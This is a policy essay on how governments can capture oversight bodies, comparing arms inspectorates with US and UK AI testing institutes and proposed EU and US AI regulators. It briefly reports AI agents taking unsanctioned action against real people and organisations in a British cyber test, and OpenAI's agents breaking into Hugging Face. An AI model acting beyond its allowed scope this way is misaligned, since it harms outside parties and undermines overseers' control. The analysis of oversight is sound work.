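Kelley was defending his own team's work, but it proved correct. The CIA-led group that searched Iraq after the invasion found no weapons of mass destruction. The inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons had been less definite. Their head, Hans Blix, reported unanswered questions and told the Council in January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, which supporters of the war could also quote.

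Stronger legal protection would not have helped these inspectors, because they were already reporting facts that the United States, the Council's most powerful member, did not want to hear. The American government had little reason to listen, and the other members could not stop it from invading.

Accurate findings can still become useful later. The Security Council did not punish Syria for the attacks that the OPCW attributed to its government, although OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government began working with the OPCW to find and destroy what remained of the chemical weapons programme. It also helped the IAEA resolve questions about Syria's nuclear activities, which inspectors had kept open for years while Assad's government would not answer them.

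### Votes, money, publication and intelligence

Voting rules decided several of these cases.

| Decision | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW council: no confidence in Bustani, March 2002 | 17 | 5 | Two-thirds of all members | Failed |
| OPCW conference: dismissing Bustani, April 2002 | 48 | 7 | Two-thirds of votes cast | Passed |
| OPCW conference: identifying attackers, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | Two-thirds of votes cast | Passed |
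| Security Council: renewing the North Korea panel, March 2024 | 13 | 1 | Nine votes and no veto | Failed |
| IAEA board: finding Iran in breach, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | Majority of votes cast | Passed |

Russia voted against both the OPCW's new powers and the finding on Iran, but without a veto it could not block either. The lack of a veto also meant that no single state could block Bustani's dismissal. If dismissal had required two-thirds of all members, the United States would have needed 97 votes, and it had only 48. But the same threshold would have defeated the 2018 proposal, whose 82 votes came from only about 42% of the OPCW's 193 members. A new inspectorate could require two-thirds of all members to dismiss its head but only two-thirds of votes cast to start an investigation.

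The default outcome when members cannot agree also matters. The joint investigation in Syria and the North Korea panel would each end unless the Security Council renewed them, so one veto was enough to close them. The sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date, so Russia could not end them the same way. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately made the return of sanctions the default. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning in September, although they refused to recognise them.

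A permanent mandate is of limited use if one member can threaten the budget. The OPCW could have resisted the United States more easily in 2002 if it had held a reserve large enough to replace the American contribution for a year, about 22% of its annual spending. The UN paid for its chemical and biological inspectors in Iraq with a small share of the country's oil revenue, so no member could put pressure on them by withholding its dues. Few inspectorates will have access to a similar source of funding.

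International inspectors and investigators work under different publication rules. The IAEA sends its reports on individual countries to member states in confidence, and the Associated Press learned of the November 2026 report on Iran because it saw a copy. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, also makes public statements to its board. Leaks are likely when so many governments have the same document, but leaks are less reliable than a right to publish. The UN panel on North Korea depended on the Security Council to release its reports. China blocked the release of one in 2011, but it leaked.

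Intelligence from other states can help inspectors decide where to look. Kelley credits the United States, Britain, France and Germany with excellent tips in Iraq in the 1990s, and satellite pictures helped the IAEA challenge North Korea's declaration. But inspectors with close ties to intelligence services can lose their access. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's inspections in Iraq to spy on the government. Iraq had made that accusation for years, and the reports helped to discredit the inspection body, which the UN replaced that December.

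Governments can also withhold intelligence or supply false claims. The IAEA was well placed to deal with this in 2003 because several governments gave it information and its inspectors could check the sites themselves. It can still study satellite images of Iran, but these cannot show whether a sealed container still holds the uranium inspectors last saw in it.

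## What has happened to AI testing institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom

The first national AI testing institutes date from 2023, so they have a much shorter record than nuclear inspectors or election commissions. The American institute has changed its name twice, and in 2026 it lost two directors in about three months. The British institute has had an easier time, although it has no more legal protection than the American one.

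### The American centre before 2026

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement. The institute could not compel companies to do anything, but in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

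In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, people expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI, but it kept testing models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The centre's new mission gave it duties that can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them testing American models for national security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A report that exposed a serious flaw in an American model could give foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

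### Two directors leave

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lasted four days. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In the Commerce Department's account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

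A tester who recently worked for a developer may have a conflict of interest, and critics raised this concern about the former Meta lobbyist who joined Ireland's privacy regulator. But the objection to Burns was reportedly about Anthropic in particular. Earlier that year, the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

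Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In May, however, NIST had described Fall simply as the centre's director. Some politicians have since said that the White House forced Fall out, but there is little public evidence for this.

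In early November the centre still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was filling in.

### A deleted page and an order to stop publishing

On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can measure the models' capabilities.

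Within six days, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement, and the link led first to an error message and then to the centre's home page (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The deletion hid very little because news organisations had already covered the agreements. The centre continued testing.

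A more serious intervention followed on 2 June, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

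A week later The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials worried that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share results within the government. Asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

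An episode that same month showed what the public can lose when a testing body cannot make its own public statements. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations, according to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

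The centre was the government's main testing body, but it seems to have had little influence on these decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. The public learned the testers' view of the safeguards from Anthropic. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP*, the company said the testers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That may be accurate, but a company has every reason to quote only the favourable parts of an assessment.

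### What the centre still publishes

In early December NIST listed several publications that had come out since the June instruction, including assessments of three Chinese models. The Associated Press's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. The table shows the centre's main public reports on particular models, including those it published as the AI Safety Institute.

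| Published | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the British institute | United States |
| December 2024 | o1, with the British institute | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *June 2026* | *Instruction to pause public reports* | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
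| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the British institute | China |
| After mid-August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

The centre published three of these reports in the eight months before the instruction and three more in the six months after it. If the instruction originally covered every model, officials had relaxed it for Chinese models by mid-July.

The last report on an American model came out in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the table also doesn't show that reports on American models alone stopped in June. The June instruction may have prevented new ones, but it did not end a regular series. NIST's list is also incomplete. It leaves out the Kimi K2 Thinking report, which NIST published on a separate page, so it could be missing a report on an American model too.

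Most of the centre's work was secret even before June. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful. Companies may be more willing to hand over unreleased models with weakened safeguards if they expect the results to stay private.

Some information about American models still reaches the public through reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment compares the model's hacking ability with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models, which the report does not name, completed 28.5. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the score shows how well the models can hack but not how easily a member of the public could get them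 to do it. A buyer choosing between two American developers would learn little from it.

The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to study whether these models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing such findings. A desire to protect American companies would not alone explain this, since those companies would benefit from bad publicity about their Chinese rivals. Officials may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, or the centre may have assigned its few staff to security tests.

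### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the first of the letters to the administration on 26 June, asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the security concerns and supported a role for the NSA, but argued that public findings help outside researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

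On 3 August the five Democratic senators asked which agencies evaluate the risks of AI models, what role the centre plays, and whether outside experts can take part. Ten days later Khanna wrote to ask for the specific reasons why the two directors left, the page was deleted and the reports were blocked.

Concern in both parties makes it harder for the White House to dismiss criticism as partisan. But no one is required to answer a letter, and Democrats were in the minority in both chambers. Lawmakers have also proposed bills to establish the centre in law, which would give Congress a statute to defend.

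### Moving closer to the White House

At the end of September Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", and leading technology companies signed a voluntary pact to police themselves (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). The US testing centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

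The new name does not change any test results, but the title of the centre's latest draft guidance refers to "SI-Driven Uplift", which shows how quickly the president's wishes affect its technical work.

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns left. White House influence over the centre therefore seems to have begun well before the autumn. Budd had addressed his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, and sent Lutnick a copy.

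In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no formal independence in the sense used here, although the AP report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes it as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the department's head, and no law guarantees the centre's director a term or gives the centre a right to publish.

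### Muted findings or better coordination

Critics fear that the White House could have the centre's findings altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Defenders of the arrangement reply that a centre closer to the president would be more prominent and perhaps better funded, and that its staff need to be close to decision-makers. A White House official also complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

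The US government has struggled to coordinate its decisions on AI, and even an independent testing body is of little use if nobody consults it. During the dispute over Anthropic's models in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the commerce secretary, the White House chief of staff and several others all had a say. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports a clash between Cairncross and Bessent.

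But officials can give evaluators a place in meetings without controlling what they publish. Cairncross was among the officials who paused the centre's reports, and its senior staff are now due to report to him and one other person. The promise of more money is also unproven, because the centre's regular budget was still $10 million a year in November.

National security is a good reason to withhold some findings. A report that explains exactly how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals until the developer fixes the problem. National security is a weaker reason to withhold a general description of what a model can do. The British institute published an evaluation of Mythos in April. In July, when Moonshot AI was about to let anyone download its model Kimi K3, the American centre itself warned that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

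The administration also said the pause was temporary and would last while the government put the June order into effect. Six months later, that claim is harder to accept than it was in June.

Political pressure may not always favour the industry. The administration was fighting Anthropic for much of 2026, and a White House that dislikes a company may want harsh findings about it. Anthropic's account of the June tests suggests that the evaluators did not produce such findings. If evaluators work directly for the officials who decide whether to restrict a model, the public will find it harder to tell an honest warning from a political one.

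### Which levers the government used

The events of 2025 and 2026 involve most of the levers of control.

| Event | Lever | Evidence that the government used it |
|---|---|---|
| New mission, June 2025 | Legal powers, in the sense of the centre's remit | Clear, but within a minister's normal role |
| Burns's departure, April 2026 | Appointment or removal | Clear; accounts of the reason differ |
| Deleted announcement, May 2026 | Permission to publish | Clear; no reason given |
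| Other agencies put in charge of classified testing, June 2026 | Legal powers | Clear |
| Pause on public reports, June 2026 | Permission to publish | Unnamed sources; exact scope unknown |
| Fall's departure, July 2026 | Possibly removal | Weak |
| No permanent director since July 2026 | Appointment | Vacancy clear; motive unknown |
| Staff reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Staffing | Unnamed officials |

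The table omits budget and access to information. The centre has little money, but nobody has reported a cut, and developers have continued to provide their models.

None of these steps needed a vote in Congress, and no court blocked them. In the earlier model of interference, K was close to zero. Indonesia needed a new law to weaken the KPK, and Mexico needed a constitutional amendment to abolish INAI, but American officials could stop the centre's reports with an instruction that the public learned about from a newspaper. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, even a statute might not protect the centre's director from dismissal, but it could require the centre to publish.

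This short record can show what powers governments had over the institutes and how little it took to use them. Outsiders have not seen the drafts, so they cannot tell whether anyone changed a finding. Three reports before the June instruction and three after it are too few to establish a trend. The interventions also coincided with shocks, including the release of Mythos and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so a government with no wish to silence its testers might also have reorganised them that year.

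### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of the government's technology department and, like the American centre, has no statutory basis and no power to stop the release of a model. The two bodies differ much more in funding and reputation than in legal status.

The Associated Press says the American centre's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding. The ratios differ mainly because the Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre can spend over two years, for a total of about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute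 has more than three times as many staff.

Funding has helped the institute hire people whom developers respect. According to an article published by CEPA, an American think tank, it has recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading companies and evaluated more than 30 advanced models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped people make biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to test the model's safety. Within a week, it publicly warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

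A policy fellow funded by Google wrote the article, and the institute tests Google's models, but others also rate the institute highly. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) credits the institute with world-leading technical credibility. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The difference may partly reflect what each body let the companies disclose.

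The British institute also publishes more. In July 2026 it released its first public analysis of how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). It gives away its testing software, which lets outsiders repeat some of its work. It has also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, which suggests that it is willing to publish embarrassing results.

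All of this happened at an institute with close ties to the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The American plan to bring evaluators closer to the White House would therefore not necessarily silence them. It matters more whether the officials they work with let them publish unwelcome results.

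The British government has had little reason so far to stop its AI testing institute from publishing critical reports. Most of the developers the institute tests are American, so a critical report does not usually embarrass a British minister. The institute's openness is good evidence of how it behaves when ministers support it. But there is no comparable evidence of what would happen if it found a dangerous flaw in a system the government had bought, or upset a company ministers were trying to attract to Britain.

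### What a hostile British minister could do

A hostile British minister would have almost the same options as the American administration. The institute's staff are civil servants who answer to the minister, so the minister could normally delay a report by telling them to. The minister could also move the work to an intelligence agency and cite national security. An interim director who hopes for the permanent job also has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the minister.

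The UK government has changed the institute's remit without passing a law. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government may reasonably set such priorities, but a later minister could use the same freedom to exclude a subject because the findings were inconvenient.

The minister could also cut the budget, and many evaluators would probably leave for the companies they test before a new government restored the money.

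Even a supportive minister cannot guarantee the institute access to models, because a developer could withhold its next one after a harsh report. The American government could also block access. Its June order to Anthropic, as worded, covered all foreign nationals, including British evaluators. A similar order before a model's release could prevent the institute from testing the model at all.

The institute's reputation is its main defence. Developers use its results to fix their models, Britain's cybersecurity agency works with it, and foreign governments respect it. Carpenter found that this kind of varied support protected American agencies, but the institute's supporters would first have to notice any interference. Quick publication makes them more likely to notice. With Mythos, a minister would have had less than a week to suppress the evaluation, and anyone expecting it could have asked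 why it was late.

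## How proposed national AI regulators measure up

No statute protects the American testing centre or the British institute. The European Union has set up AI regulators by law, and members of the US Congress have proposed doing the same. The record of older oversight bodies helps us judge these designs, but AI regulators differ from those bodies in several ways.

### Where AI regulators differ from older bodies

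An AI regulator depends heavily on the companies it oversees, because evaluators often need a developer's engineers to explain a model and its computers to run it. By contrast, an election commission produces most of its own records, and a privacy regulator can enter a company's offices and demand its data. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, outside evaluators complain of inconsistent access before a model's release and get days rather than weeks to work. The same survey examined 127 prohibitions on particular uses, capabilities or outcomes of AI. More than half do not specify who would notice a breach, and only about eight name a monitor other than the party the rule restricts. This dependence on developers makes industry capture easier, because a regulator that upsets one may get less information next time.

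Secrecy makes political capture easier. Much AI testing concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, so officials can often plausibly cite national security to classify a finding that embarrasses them.

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they can pay an evaluator several times a government salary. A small group of inspectors will also deal with the same executives for years. But a few companies are easier to watch than many, and each has a reason to report a rival that breaks the rules.

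Most AI regulators will serve a smaller public than an election commission does, so fewer people will notice if a minister interferes. But a foreign institute can test the same model, though it could not run another country's election. A minister who suppresses a report on a model already on sale therefore gains little if testers abroad publish theirs. This protection is weaker before release, when only invited evaluators can see the model, and it hardly applies to a system a government builds for its own use.

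The older cases are therefore a better guide to political capture than to industry capture. A minister can dismiss a director or cut a budget in much the same way whatever the body inspects, but few older bodies oversaw an industry as rich and concentrated as AI.

### National authorities under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale and can fine companies. Each state must also name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify certain systems. The European Commission's *Article 70* page sets out the Act's requirements for both. The Act gives them much less protection than the GDPR gives data protection authorities.

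| Subject | GDPR | AI Act, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | "Complete independence" | "Independently, impartially and without bias" |
| Instructions | Members may not seek or take them | No explicit ban |
| Term of office | At least four years | No rule |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for the post | No rule |
| Money | Separate public budget | "Adequate" resources, with a report to the Commission every two years |
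| Staff | The authority chooses its own | Enough people with expertise in AI, data, security and rights |

The AI Act builds on product safety law, which partly explains the difference. A ministry that inspects household appliances rarely cares which one fails, but it may care a great deal if the failing product is the system its own government uses to screen benefit claims.

States have used their freedom under the Act very differently, according to a list of national authorities from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, while Finland divided it among existing regulators. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister. Hungary made a government minister its market surveillance authority. The Commission could argue in court that Hungary's choice breaches Article 70, but the Act's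 weaker wording makes the outcome uncertain.

The Act is stricter in some areas where the state is the likely user. A member state must assign oversight of high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections to its data protection authority or another body with equivalent independence. This is the Act's best protection against political capture, although it does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. Denmark and Malta have given their data protection authorities a broader role, making each one of several market surveillance authorities, and a Luxembourg bill would put its authority in charge. Many data protection authorities were already short of money, so new duties without new funds could weaken both their data protection work and their AI oversight.

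States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had named both kinds, twelve had made partial progress and six had named neither. The European Commission can take legal action against a state that misses the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page. Some of the delay is ordinary legislative slowness. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in February 2026 that still had to pass both chambers. But the delay still benefits a government that dislikes scrutiny, because it has no need to interfere with a regulator until one exists.

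### The AI Office inside the Commission

National authorities have little power over the most capable general-purpose models. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the European Commission alone supervises these models, through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency with its own legal protection.

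This arrangement protects the Office from national governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. A prime minister who wants to shield a national AI company can lobby the Commission but cannot order the Office to drop a case.

The Office has no similar protection from the commissioners themselves, who are also responsible for trade and industrial policy. If the American government threatened tariffs should the EU fine an American developer, the commissioners weighing that threat would also control the investigation, and they could let it stall. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

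A panel of independent scientists can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which makes it harder for officials to claim they did not know. But the Commission chooses the panel and decides how to respond to the alert.

### The American bills

The more modest of two plans Congress has considered is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the American testing centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026. According to Transformer, the bill would authorise $20 million for the centre, twice its regular budget, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

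A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, and Transformer argues that it would also help to insulate the centre from politics. But officials stopped the centre's reports in June without abolishing it, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably still have its director dismissed. A clause requiring publication by a fixed date would address the stopping of reports more directly than a larger budget would.

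The ambitious plan began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The draft would have given the centre $100 million a year for three years and put it in charge of licensing private verifiers, but Roll Call reports that the centre's authority would have ended three years after the law passed. A hostile president could have let that authority lapse simply by blocking an extension, much as Guatemala's president let the mandate of the country's anti-corruption commission expire.

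The draft also overrode some state laws, and lost most of its Democratic support as a result. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced its section on advanced models separately, as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This bill does not mention the testing centre. It gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without the Senate confirmation required for the department's other under secretaries. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office. The bill gives the office no dedicated funding or special hiring powers, but requires it to write most of the rules within 180 days.

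None of this is law yet. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills had passed a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### How licensed verifiers would work

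Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that wants to become a verifier would submit a plan of its methods to the under secretary and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would then have to hire a licensed verifier.

The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it would report on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge the response. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30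 days of receiving it.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, even if the developer used it only internally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court.

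Some of these rules would make it harder to suppress a finding. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so neither can quietly ask for changes first. It must also record any serious limits on its access. Supporters like the design's flexibility. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises the bill for not fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods.

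The bill does much less to protect verifiers from the government. It repeatedly requires them to be independent of the AI industry but never of the administration that licenses them. The under secretary could revoke a licence after finding that new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, which would be easy to claim in such a fast-moving field. The under secretary could also raise the computing and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but not lower them. Developers who learned to build dangerous models with less computing power could therefore fall outside the law.

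The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have little role in assessing a military or intelligence agency's use of a model, even if that use were dangerous.

State attorneys general could sue developers that broke the rules, which would provide some protection if the federal government refused to act. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would freeze the state's case, so an administration friendly to the developer could file one and pursue it slowly. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties in this area. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring independent audits. Laws like that would matter most if a president had captured the federal office.

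### South Korea, Japan and the twenty-jurisdiction survey

Outside the EU, South Korea is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed with binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. A ministry enforces its AI law, and fines cannot exceed 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The law exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and a presidential decree defines what that covers. A government could therefore exempt more of its own systems without asking parliament to change the law.

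Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The prime minister leads the body that coordinates AI policy. This arrangement can work well while the government wants criticism, but it gives officials no independent position from which to criticise the government.

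Both countries fit a wider pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, compared with 53 ministries, 33 industry-specific regulators and 15 data protection authorities. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers. One of those four is the EU's AI Office and two are in the United Arab Emirates, where the government is unelected, so enforcement powers are a poor guide to independence.

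An existing regulator that takes on AI work may already have a budget, a reputation and legal protection. Financial regulators can also get banks to follow non-binding AI guidance, because the banks expect questions about it at the next inspection. But these regulators mostly oversee companies that use AI, not the developers that decide what a model can do.

### Scoring four designs

The table scores four designs on the seven levers of control. The scores are this author's judgement. A 0 means the government could use the lever through an internal decision. A 1 means it could use the lever but would face delay, a legal test or another institution. A 2 means it would have to break the law or change a law that it cannot change alone. For the AI Office, "the government" means the Commission's political leaders.

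| Lever | Data protection authority with AI duties | EU AI Office | US centre under the AI Security and Innovation Act | Private verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Removal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Staffing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Legal powers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Access to information | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission to publish | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
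| **Total out of 14** | **10** | **6** | **2** | **9** |

The government decides which organisations are licensed as private verifiers but not who runs them, so the private verifier scores 1 for appointment. The government cannot dismiss a verifier's director, but it can revoke the licence if it makes one of the findings listed in the bill. The verifier could challenge that finding in court, so removal also scores 1. Developers pay the verifier, and it hires its own staff, so budget and staffing each score 2.

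Legal powers score 1 because the bill sets the verifier's main duties but lets the under secretary write the detailed rules and raise the thresholds. Access scores 1 because a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the US attorney general could decline to sue and could freeze a state's suit. Publication scores 1 because the developer must publish the report but can remove passages to protect national security or for other reasons, and the under secretary settles disputes over removals. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9.

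Like Gilardi's index, the totals treat every lever as equally important. This is a weakness because a government that wants to silence an institution needs only one lever that works, so a design's lowest score may matter more than its total. The data protection authority and the verifier have no zeros, the AI Office has three, and the US centre has five. Hungary's arrangement is not in the table because its regulator is a minister, who has almost no independence to lose.

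### How long each design might last

The US centre would probably stop publishing unwelcome findings within weeks of a hostile administration taking office. In 2026 officials reportedly paused its reports within about a week of the president's June order, and the proposed statute would not clearly stop them from doing so again. The centre could stay open for years while its staff kept testing models and sending the results to the White House.

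A hostile Commission could stall the AI Office's investigations within months. The Office's legal powers would last longer, because changing the AI Act requires approval from both the European Parliament and the member states' ministers. The Commission proposed its last major amendments in November 2025, and they were law by late July 2026. If the Parliament refused to weaken the Office, a friendlier Commission could later revive it with its powers intact.

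A data protection authority would probably stay independent for two or three years under a government that dislikes scrutiny. The GDPR sets a minimum term of four years, so a government that takes office at a random point in a four-year term would wait two years on average before it could choose a new head. It could act sooner by replacing the whole authority, as Hungary did at the end of 2011. The EU's court ruled against Hungary, but too late to help the dismissed commissioner.

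Private verifiers might stay independent for a year or two, because the under secretary would have to give public notice of new rules and could be sued for revoking a licence. But a verifier with one or two large customers would have to close if it lost its licence, so a private warning from an official could make it give in much earlier.

All these estimates assume that courts enforce the law and that the government does not control the legislature completely. If it does, as in Mexico after 2024, it may be able to undo even the strongest design by passing an amendment.

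### Capture by the companies

The private verifier's biggest weakness, which the scorecard leaves out, is that its customer is the company it examines. A developer could choose the verifier it expected to be most lenient. The bill would deter some of this by revoking the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might profit for years before anyone found out.

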